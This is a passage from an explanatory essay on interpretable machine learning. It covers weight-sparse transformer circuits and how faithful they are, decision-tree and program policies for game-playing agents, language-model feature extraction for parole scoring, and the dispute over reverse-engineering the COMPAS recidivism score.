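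Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program. In one task, the right choice is ".add" if a variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string. For each task, a search program looks for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that still performs the task. It can switch off any node by fixing it at its average value. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the token's list of numbers. The search stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right answer.

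They measure interpretability by the number of edges in the circuit, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a circuit in which a single neuron reads one channel and writes to another has three nodes and two edges. The count is only a proxy, since even a small circuit can be hard to understand, so the team also studied three circuits by hand. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each.

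### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string has to close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head compares the last token with all the earlier ones. It gives most weight to tokens where the detector is active, which here means the opening mark.
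3. The head copies the second neuron's value from the opening mark to the last token.
4. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

To do this copying, an attention head weights each token in proportion to $e^s$, where $s$ measures how well the token matches. In a made-up example, $s$ is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, so the mark receives $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or 94%, of the weight. If the second neuron has a value of +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the last token receives about +0.94 or −0.94, which clearly indicates which mark to write.

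Every quantity in this account has a meaning, and a reader doesn't have to take anything between the steps on trust. In this respect, it is closer to the CORELS rule list than anything in the bird classifiers or Steerling is. But it explains only one choice between two tokens. This task uses nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the network. Only some of the nodes mean the same thing across all the training data.

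### An error that the circuit revealed

Another task asks whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A nested list, with one list inside another, needs two. The model detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far, which gives roughly

$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

A second head checks whether this signal exceeds a threshold, and if it does, the model writes two closing brackets. Dividing by the number of tokens makes the count unreliable, because the signal shrinks as the list gets longer. With ten tokens, a flat list gives a signal of 0.1 and a nested list 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. A nested list with 40 tokens gives only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so we would expect the model to wrongly close it with one bracket.

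Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete model, not just the circuit, and the model did fail on long nested lists. They could also cause the opposite error by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment before a flat list. More surprisingly, dense models of similar ability, whose workings nobody had traced, also failed on the long lists.

This is a small example, in a language model, of Rudin's point that readable models help people find mistakes. A thorough tester might have tried long lists anyway, but the researchers could see from the circuit which inputs to try and why the model would fail on them. But their simple account of the circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and they doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task beforehand.

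### Paying in accuracy or in compute

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model chosen to have the same loss on the training distribution, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The sparse model lost no accuracy because of how the pair was chosen, but it needed more compute to reach the same loss. Cost therefore needs two definitions. Let $D(C)$ be the loss of the best dense model a developer can train with compute $C$, and $S(C)$ the loss of the best sparse one.

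- The accuracy cost at equal compute is $S(C) - D(C)$.
- The compute cost at equal accuracy is the factor $k$ for which $S(kC) = D(C)$.

Gao and colleagues put $k$ at 100 to 1,000, both for training and for running the model. Suppose that a dense model's loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.06}$, the rate Madsen and colleagues measured for ordinary autoregressive models. With $k = 100$, a sparse model does only as well as a dense one with a hundredth of the compute, so its loss is $100^{0.06}$, or 1.32, times as high as that of a dense model with the same compute. With $k = 1{,}000$, it is 1.51 times as high. The two groups' models learned from different text, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a model with a loss this much higher would be far weaker.

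The recidivism comparison didn't have to separate lost accuracy from extra computing. CORELS found its rule list in under a minute, and a court can apply the list by hand. The information in the records limited accuracy, so extra computing would not have made either kind of model much better. Simple models can need far more computing there too, as the sparsest decision trees did in the study by Billa and colleagues, but the amount is so small that even a hundredfold increase is manageable. If a language model developer's largest training run occupies all its chips for three months, a run that needed a hundred times as much computing would take 25 years on the same chips.

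Much of the factor comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second that way, but only about 60 trillion in its more flexible circuits, which can skip scattered zeros. Training also has to calculate changes to the missing connections, so it still needs the full matrices. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 50 million nonzero weights needs matrices with 50 billion entries. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to reduce the factor, and they note that many of their models' neurons end up doing nothing. But they argue that even purpose-built chips could not eliminate the factor, because being able to connect any part to any other takes up space on the chip. They think such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

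Gao and colleagues found that larger models improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size within the range they tested. At a fixed total size, removing more connections makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowers the loss and makes circuits smaller. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, which, in the terms of Dziugaite and colleagues, enlarges the set of permitted models without allowing any of them more connections. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is a modest size.

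Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar assessment in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks. They consider the gains in interpretability potentially substantial and list unstable training and poor scalability as the main limitations. They are slightly more hopeful than the method's inventors that making models both larger and sparser could lead to capable interpretable ones. Leo Gao, the method's lead author, calls the expense "a terrible cost" in his post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He accepts the downside of having to train a new model in return for clean circuits, so he isn't really proposing the method as a replacement for dense models.

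A less severe restriction seems to require a smaller sacrifice. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons can be active at once instead of restricting the connections. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. To test whether the neurons have clear meanings, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

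In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, a model with 8 active neurons needed layers eight times as wide as those of a dense model with the same loss. They emphasise a smaller figure, 2.3, which is the increase in width needed to go from 64 active neurons to 8 at the same loss. A factor of eight is still much less than 100, though width and compute are not the same thing. Restricting the number of active neurons also does less to make the model traceable, because each active neuron still reads from and writes to every channel, and anyone tracing the wiring has to follow all those connections.

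### Whether the circuits are the model's own

The figure of 16 depends on the search program finding circuits that the model actually uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed most of the basic result. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then gave the search a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a phrase with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. The model had never learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

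Because the search can choose which of thousands of nodes to switch off, it can apparently build a mechanism from parts that do something else in the full model. Drori found nodes whose meaning changed after pruning. In one circuit, an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, whereas in the full model it focused on the name.

He also tested sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should refer to the first person. In the examples that guided the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model usually gave the right answer even when both people had the same gender, with an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits got nearly all of those cases wrong, so they must have relied on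 the second person's gender, and they would have badly misled anyone who used them to predict the model's behaviour.

Drori criticizes the search, not sparse training. He also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The bracket circuit has stronger evidence behind it than most, because it correctly predicted new errors in the complete model. Most of the 20 circuits used to calculate the factor of 16 have not been tested this way, and a stricter search could change that figure.

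### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains one task, but the same weight may serve many. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters, across all the text a model was built for. They delete the weight, find the places where the predictions change most, and have a language model write up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They score a rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies:

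$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_0},$$

where $L_0$ is the original loss. If deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75 and if restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 0.25. It may not apply to more than half of all positions.

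| Model | Passed on one new text sample | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Sparse training improved the result about sixfold between the two models of simple stories, but even in the best model, 85% of the remaining weights failed the strict test. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which doesn't match either column. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to something more abstract fails even if it has a clear role. The results also depend on which language model writes the rules, which can change them by up to about 30 percentage points, although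 the order of the four models stays the same. And a rule that passes shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. A bank auditor with the same kind of information would know which applicants a column affects but not whether it raises or lowers their risk.

### Returning to a finished model

Since developers are unlikely to deploy weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with small bridges before each attention and neuron layer. Each bridge converted the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's, and vice versa. Training rewarded accurate conversion. It also rewarded matching the dense model's own predictions when one model ran the early layers and the other ran the rest.

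A researcher can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change back to the dense model. In one trial, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and the team changed the sparse model's "quotation type" channel to indicate a single mark. The translated change sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. A similar trial, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both trials used a sparse model with only four layers, and the team calls the results preliminary.

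With a bridge, the system people use is again a black box, and the readable model is a second one fitted to it, so Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanation applies. A bridge does provide better evidence than the usual stand-in, which only copies outputs, because it also matches the internal states and researchers can test it by intervening. But it doesn't make the dense model interpretable.

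Newer attempts to scale the idea take the same route. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) skips the second training run and approximates each chosen weight matrix in a finished model as the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. Each intermediate unit then reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, and researchers can switch it off on its own. Fitting the factors takes less than 1% of the data that rival methods need, because the method keeps the dense model's abilities and accepts an approximate account of them. Yan and colleagues applied it to one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, and to all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the much smaller GPT-2 Small (2019). In GPT-2, the approximation errors built up from layer to layer, so the team had to retrain the nonzero values.

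Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the resources needed by tracing only part of what a model does. A developer could train a bridged sparse model only on text that involves deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals, and leave the rest of the dense model unexplained. Even then, they expect complex behaviour in capable models to involve extremely large circuits that people could read only with automated help, and they say some of that behaviour may have no simple description.

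## Can agents be interpretable, or be confined to building interpretable tools?

An agent takes a series of actions rather than making a single prediction, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Its policy is the function $a = \pi(s)$ that maps the state $s$ it observes to the action $a$ it takes. A policy is interpretable if a person can follow how the state leads to the action, as in "if the ball is above the paddle, move up".

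Policies are harder to make readable than classifiers, partly because small errors accumulate. Suppose a simple policy chooses an acceptable action 99% of the time and any other action ends the game. Its chance of surviving 200 steps is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. The range of possible actions can also be open-ended. The Atari game Seaquest allows 18 actions, whereas an agent working on a computer can type any text. The designers of COMPAS could settle on 137 questions and one outcome, but nobody can list in advance every fact a software agent will need or every result its actions may have. Researchers have mostly studied interpretable policies in video games and simulated robots, where such lists are possible.

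### Decision trees that play games

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that turns a trained neural policy into a decision tree. The tree maps each state to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests.

1. A neural network learns to play by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning.
2. The network plays some games, and VIPER records each state with the action the network took.
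3. VIPER fits a tree to these examples.
4. The tree plays. VIPER adds the states that the tree reached to the examples, along with the actions the network would have chosen there.
5. VIPER repeats the last two steps (80 rounds in all for the game Pong) and keeps the best tree.

The fourth step is needed because a tree that had learned only from the network's games wouldn't know how to recover from its own mistakes. VIPER also trains the tree more heavily on states where a mistake is expensive. The weight of a state is

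$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the future score the network expects from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the score it expects if it first takes action $a$. In Pong, if the ball is far away, the worst move might lower the expected score from 5 to 4.9, for a weight of 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move might lower it to 4, for a weight of 1. With these weights, a tree of 769 nodes played Pong perfectly. Without them, the tree needed 7,967.

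| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The trees matched the networks on three tasks and scored 4% lower on the fourth. Each tree replaces the network and makes the moves itself, so it is not an after-the-fact explanation. But *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that trees made this way play poorly when they can't imitate the network.

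The larger trees are also hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are not interpretable, because people couldn't do the calculations themselves. This seems too strict for a single move in Pong, which takes at most 16 questions to work out. But nobody could keep all 769 nodes in mind, let alone 9,757.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them. In simplified Pong, they used a program that searches for any starting position from which the tree would lose. Although the tree had a perfect score in play, the program found a losing position near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't make this mistake, but the team couldn't tell whether it made others. After they added one node to the tree, the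 program proved in under five seconds that the tree would never lose. The tree's simple structure made this proof possible without anyone having to read the whole tree.

### A Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) applied the concept bottleneck to agents. Its agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER converts the network into a decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, a reader can see that the agent turned right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

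The team compared SCoBots with ordinary neural agents that learned from the screen image. They also tested guided SCoBots, where a person removed concepts that seemed unimportant and, in some games, added rewards for sensible behaviour. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

| Game | Neural agent | SCoBot without guidance | Guided SCoBot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
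| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The column without guidance is the fairer comparison, because the neural agents didn't get the extra rewards that guided SCoBots received in Skiing and Kangaroo. Without guidance, SCoBots scored at least as high as the neural agents in every game but Freeway, where they were slightly behind. But the neural agents were not very strong. On an older version of the games, which doesn't randomly repeat the player's last action, the same kind of network scored 10,433 on Asterix and 13,297 on Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues don't report SCoBots' scores on that version.

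Reading the Pong tree revealed that the agent based its moves on the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the two heights are 99.6% correlated. When the team hid the opponent's paddle, the SCoBot and the neural agent both dropped to the level of random play. The team fixed the SCoBot by deleting the opponent from its list of objects, and it then played well with the opponent's paddle visible or hidden.

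The neural agent had the same fault, but the usual after-the-fact explanation, a map of the screen areas that most influenced its moves, had not exposed it. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play. This supports Rudin's objection to such explanations better than the COMPAS case does, because the team could change the game and show that the maps were misleading. The readable agent had learned the same shortcut in training, so interpretability helped only because someone looked at the tree and found it odd.

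### Features supplied in advance

Software read the objects' positions directly from the game's memory, so SCoBots did not have to find them in the picture. The agent received something very close to a table, with named columns such as "ball, height". VIPER's Pong tree likewise used seven numbers describing the ball and the player's own paddle, while the network it imitated worked from images. These studies made $h$ readable and supplied $g$ from outside. They extend Rudin's result from single predictions to sequences of actions, but they leave out the raw inputs that made images difficult.

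To test the effect of worse inputs, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels at random. Performance fell noticeably only in Kangaroo, but the agents in this test chose actions with a neural network, not a readable tree. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a SCoBot that learns to find the objects itself, again on Atari games. A list of objects is not always enough. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent also needs the layout of the maze, which Delfosse and colleagues leave to future work.

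In a larger evaluation, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 simple policies by imitating neural ones. They rewrote each as a plain list of instructions and used its length and running time to estimate how hard it would be for a person to follow. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Fairly simple policies could solve Pong, with 20 state variables, and the running robot, with 17, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180.

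The evidence on Seaquest is limited, because only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games and the trees had size limits. Simplicity helped in some tasks. Only reasonably simple policies could win at Pong, which fits the theory that a restricted class of models overfits less. No single type of policy was best in every task. A tree offered the best balance in Pong, while a very small neural network did in a moon-landing game.

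With Mansour and Moshkovitz, Rudin also made the no-trade-off argument for agents in a 2022 paper on mazes. Kohler and colleagues describe the paper as proving that a small decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. They object that the proof doesn't show that people would understand such a tree.

Newer work has stayed with similar tasks. *ReShap* (2026) builds interpretable policies for two Atari games and one simulated physics task, and includes a study with human participants. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) tries to make only the agent's choice between skills readable, and again gives the agent the objects in advance. Explaining only the high-level choices may be more realistic for complex agents, but it leaves the individual actions as opaque as before.

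### Policies written as programs

A computer program can express loops, memory and plans that would make a decision tree enormous. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues noted that neural networks outperformed program policies even at balancing a pole. Language models have changed this, because they can write a program, test it in a game and revise it. The finished program runs without the model.

*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) reports that Python programs written this way were competitive with neural agents on Atari games after 52% to 98% less training time. In *Code to Control* (2026), programs outscored a language model that chose every action on all six Atari games tested. They also beat a neural agent on all six games when it had trained for 100,000 steps, but on only three when it had trained much longer. So part of the programs' advantage is that they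 need less experience.

Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, compared programs with a much stronger model, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small Google model, wrote a Python program for each of 16 one-player text games and revised it about 89 times on average. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870 out of 1, and GPT-5.2 earned 0.844. However, the programs scored higher than GPT-5.2 on only three games, scored lower on five and tied on eight, so the result is best seen as a draw. The team didn't try complete programs on two-player games, which require a player to anticipate an opponent.

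All of those text games describe the state in words. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead tested programs that took only the screen as input, in games that kept running while the programs computed their next action. A language model with 27 billion parameters wrote each program and had up to eight one-minute attempts to test and revise it. Across 170 tasks in 34 games, the programs averaged 47.8% progress, compared with 30.9% for a neural network with two billion parameters that chose actions directly.

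This comparison favours the programs, because a larger model wrote them and only the best of up to eight attempts counts. But when that larger model played 31 of the tasks directly, the programs still did better on 20. This result is important because the programs had no object list. However, they could call ready-made visual services, so some of the recognition may happen outside the readable code.

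These scores measure how well the programs play, not how well people understand them. Readable code can also produce decisions that are hard to follow. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a language model that wrote a simulator of Connect Four, which a standard search program used to choose moves. This combination won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing moves itself. Anyone can check the simulator against the rules of the game, but the reason for a particular move depends on many simulated continuations.

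Nobody appears to have tested an interpretable agent against a frontier agent on software, web or computer-use tasks, so we don't know whether the interpretable agent would do worse. *ActionEngine* (2026) comes closest. It replaces step-by-step action on websites with a program that a supervisor could in principle inspect before it runs, but it doesn't measure whether making an agent interpretable reduces its performance.

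### Letting the black box write the rule

The program policies suggest that a frontier system could instead write a short rule or scoring system. People would check it and then use it, rather than the frontier system, to make the decisions. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) applies this idea to medicine, using language-model agents to design checklists simple enough for doctors to use at the bedside.

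People can follow a rule without understanding how it was found. A court could use a rule list from CORELS, for example, without being able to follow the search by hand. But CORELS proves that its list is the best of its kind, while a rule from a language model would come without such a proof. People would have to test that rule on past cases, as they would test one from a human expert.

Many decisions depend on documents instead of tables, so someone must extract the facts before a short rule can be applied. A language model can do that too. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), the model writes a set of yes-or-no questions and answers them for each text, and logistic regression combines the answers. The language model serves as $g$, a role that clerks and analysts filled for the recidivism data, and the logistic regression is a readable $h$.

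### Six facts from a parole file

Suppose a parole board uses a published score based on six facts: an earlier violent conviction, a disciplinary offence in the past year, a completed treatment programme, a job offer, a place to live and an earlier parole violation. A language model reads the prisoner's file and answers yes or no to each. If it is right 95% of the time on every fact, and its errors are independent, the chance that all six are correct is

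$$0.95^6 \approx 0.735.$$

If errors were independent, about 265 out of 1,000 files would contain at least one. They probably aren't, since a badly scanned file could cause several at once. However the errors are related, the share of entirely correct files would be between 70% (if no file has more than one error) and 95% (if all the errors fall in the same files).

Some errors wouldn't change the board's decision, but others could. In the five-line risk score discussed earlier, one wrong entry for prior arrests can nearly double the estimated risk.

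A model that is 95% accurate on average can also be much less reliable on rare facts. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prisoners have violated parole before, and the model is wrong about 5% of the prisoners in each group. It would correctly identify about 47 of the 50 but also report violations for about 47 of the other 950, so about half of the violations it reports would be false.

There seem to be no measurements on parole files, but there are figures for related tasks. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) extracted descriptions of the offence from Slovak criminal verdicts. Law students judged that a language model's extractions matched human annotation in about 90% of cases. Carefully written text patterns, which a person can read, did about as well, so extraction doesn't always need a black box. These patterns rely on the standard phrases and spacing in Slovak verdicts,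 and parole files may be less regular. If each of the six facts were extracted correctly only 90% of the time, and errors were independent, about 53% of files would be entirely correct.

Accuracy can be much higher when the question is simple. *FormBharo* (2026) tested models that fill in forms from spoken answers in rural India. With accurate transcripts, GPT-5.5 extracted 99.79% of the answers correctly, a rate at which about 99% of six-fact files would be entirely correct. With transcripts from speech-recognition software, the best combination of software and model reached 98.94%, or about 94% of files. One weaker model lost 35 percentage points with the same software. A board that relied on automatic transcripts of hearings would therefore need to test transcription and extraction together. Finding a fact in a long file is also harder than interpreting a direct answer.

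Human checking can reduce the errors. *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (2023) describes a system in which a person checks the facts that software proposes, including a defendant's prior convictions and signs of remorse. If checking removed half the errors in the parole example, the share of files with no errors would rise from 74% to 86%. Prior convictions are much easier to check than remorse, which two careful readers of the same file might judge differently.

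The main advantage of this arrangement is that the prisoner's lawyer can still contest individual entries and the points assigned to them, as with a score based on arrest records. If a language model read the file and returned only a risk estimate, the lawyer would have nothing so specific to challenge.

This works only if the extracted features have names. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) studies written messages in correctional facilities, linked to three-year recidivism records. Its methods include classifying a text under labels the researchers supply and turning the text into a list of numbers that captures meaning from context. A lawyer could dispute a label such as "threatening" but could hardly dispute an unnamed number in the list.

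Even named facts can carry hidden information, as the bird models' concepts did. An extractor that has read the whole file might answer "yes" to remorse because the prisoner writes well. If the score is fitted to facts recorded by people, as in the independent version of the knee X-ray model, its points won't adapt to such errors. But the extractor can still make them when the board uses it.

The approach also works only for decisions that a short rule can make. Asking a language model for a readable program doesn't guarantee a short one, and a reviewer may miss an error in thousands of lines of code as easily as in a 9,757-node tree. Some tasks have no suitable rule. Lou and colleagues left nine games out of their study because players act through free-form text, as in Mafia, where they talk to find out who is lying. Much of the work people give to frontier agents, such as answering a client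 or investigating an unfamiliar software fault, is more like those nine games than like scoring a parole file.

A frontier system can still do such work within limits set by code that people can read. Lou and colleagues also had Gemini-2.5-Flash write programs that check whether a proposed move is legal, while the model itself chose the moves. In test runs, the programs prevented every illegal move across 145 games. With this check, Gemini-2.5-Flash won 56% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38%. Reading the program shows which moves it forbids, but not why the model chose one of the moves it allows.

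## Are explanations of frontier models more reliable than explanations of COMPAS were?

When no short rule can replace a black box, people who use it must rely on after-the-fact explanations. Rudin distrusts these, and one of her main examples is ProPublica's 2016 account of COMPAS. The reporters had the scores of thousands of defendants, but they didn't have the formula and couldn't try it on new cases. Researchers can run a language model as often as they like and, if they have its weights, measure and change what happens inside it, so they can test explanations in ways that ProPublica could not.

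### A race term in a model of COMPAS

In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters describe fitting a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County. If $p$ is the chance that COMPAS rates someone as medium or high risk instead of low, their model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.526 + 0.477\,[\text{black}] + 1.308\,[\text{under 25}] - 1.356\,[\text{over 45}] + 0.269 \times \text{priors} + \dots$$

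Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. The remaining terms cover sex, other racial groups, the seriousness of the charge and whether police arrested the person again within two years. ProPublica concluded from the positive weight on "black" that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, with these factors held equal. The figure was 77% for the separate COMPAS violent crime score.

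The 45% figure applies to one type of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 who is charged with a felony, has no priors and is not arrested again. The model gives him a 17.9% chance of a higher rating if he is white and a 25.9% chance if he is black. With five priors, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, so the black defendant is only 26% more likely than a white one to get the higher rating.

Equivant states in *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* that the assessment does not use race as data. In its *Response to ProPublica*, it calls ProPublica's regressions misspecified. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) describe one way this could have happened in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. If COMPAS depends nonlinearly on age and an analyst models that relationship badly, the error can appear as an effect of race.

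An invented example shows how. Suppose that a secret score depends only on age and gives 10 points at age 20, 4 at age 40 and 2 at age 60. In the available records, members of group A are 20 or 60 years old, and members of group B are all 40. An analyst who assumes a straight-line effect of age gets this model:

$$\text{score} = 12 - 0.2 \times \text{age} + 2\,[\text{group A}].$$

| Person | Secret formula | Analyst's model |
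|---|---|---|
| Group A, aged 20 | 10 | 12 − 4 + 2 = 10 |
| Group A, aged 60 | 2 | 12 − 12 + 2 = 2 |
| Group B, aged 40 | 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 |

The analyst's model reproduces every score but wrongly includes the group, which the formula never uses. One new case, a 20-year-old from group B, would reveal the mistake, because the formula gives 10 points and the model gives 8. But an analyst who has only past records cannot run a new case through the formula.

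### The bend in the age curve

Rudin and her co-authors found evidence for a curve by testing an equation in the COMPAS guide for practitioners. The equation gives the violence score as a weighted sum in which age and age at first arrest lower the score, while a history of violence, problems with work or education, and a history of noncompliance raise it. They looked at people with no known record whose current arrest was their first. For these people, age and age at first arrest are equal, and at least some of them should have the minimum value on every item that raises the score. If the equation were right, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line.

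The lowest scores instead followed a bent line. The journal version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), reports that the violence score falls by 0.205 a year up to about age 22, by 0.070 a year up to about 35, and more slowly after that. It drops by about 0.92 between 18 and 24, but by only 0.42 over the next six years.

The 2018 version describes ProPublica as assuming a straight-line relationship with age. The journal version corrects this to three broad age groups, which matches ProPublica's published model. Age groups can cause the same problem. ProPublica treated everyone under 25 alike, so if the black defendants in that group were younger on average than the white ones, the race term would absorb part of the steep drop at young ages.

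Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and used four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal records, with and without race. With boosted trees, adding race lowered the typical error from 0.521 to 0.506 for the general score and from 0.452 to 0.443 for the violence score. Rudin and colleagues regard this as no real improvement and conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, given age and criminal history. However, adding race lowered the error slightly for all four kinds of model and both scores, so a small effect remains possible. It could come from the questions on work, education and drug use, because they expected the answers to be highly correlated with race but did not have them.

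ProPublica had a narrower aim than Rudin's criticism suggests. In *Technical Response to Northpointe*, which uses the company's earlier name, ProPublica's reporters say they wanted to know whether black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar characteristics. That can be true even if the formula ignores race, although ProPublica would still have needed to adjust for age properly. ProPublica also found, without relying on the regression, that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Rudin and colleagues show that a model based only on age is just as unequal by this measure, so the gap is evidence about who bears the errors, not about how COMPAS computes its scores.

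Rudin's group had similar trouble with its own explanation. The journal article concluded that the scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. Equivant then replied that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) repeats part of the analysis with arrests and finds a somewhat clearer relationship, so one fact from the company weakened a conclusion that careful critics had drawn from the outside.

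Equivant also called the equation in its guide informal, which Rudin's group takes as a sign that COMPAS does transform age along a curve. They acknowledge that nobody outside Equivant can verify their reconstruction. Outsiders can't verify other reconstructions either. According to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin attributed roughly 60% of the violence score to age. Rudin and colleagues object that the two professors used linear models and lacked many of the questionnaire answers.

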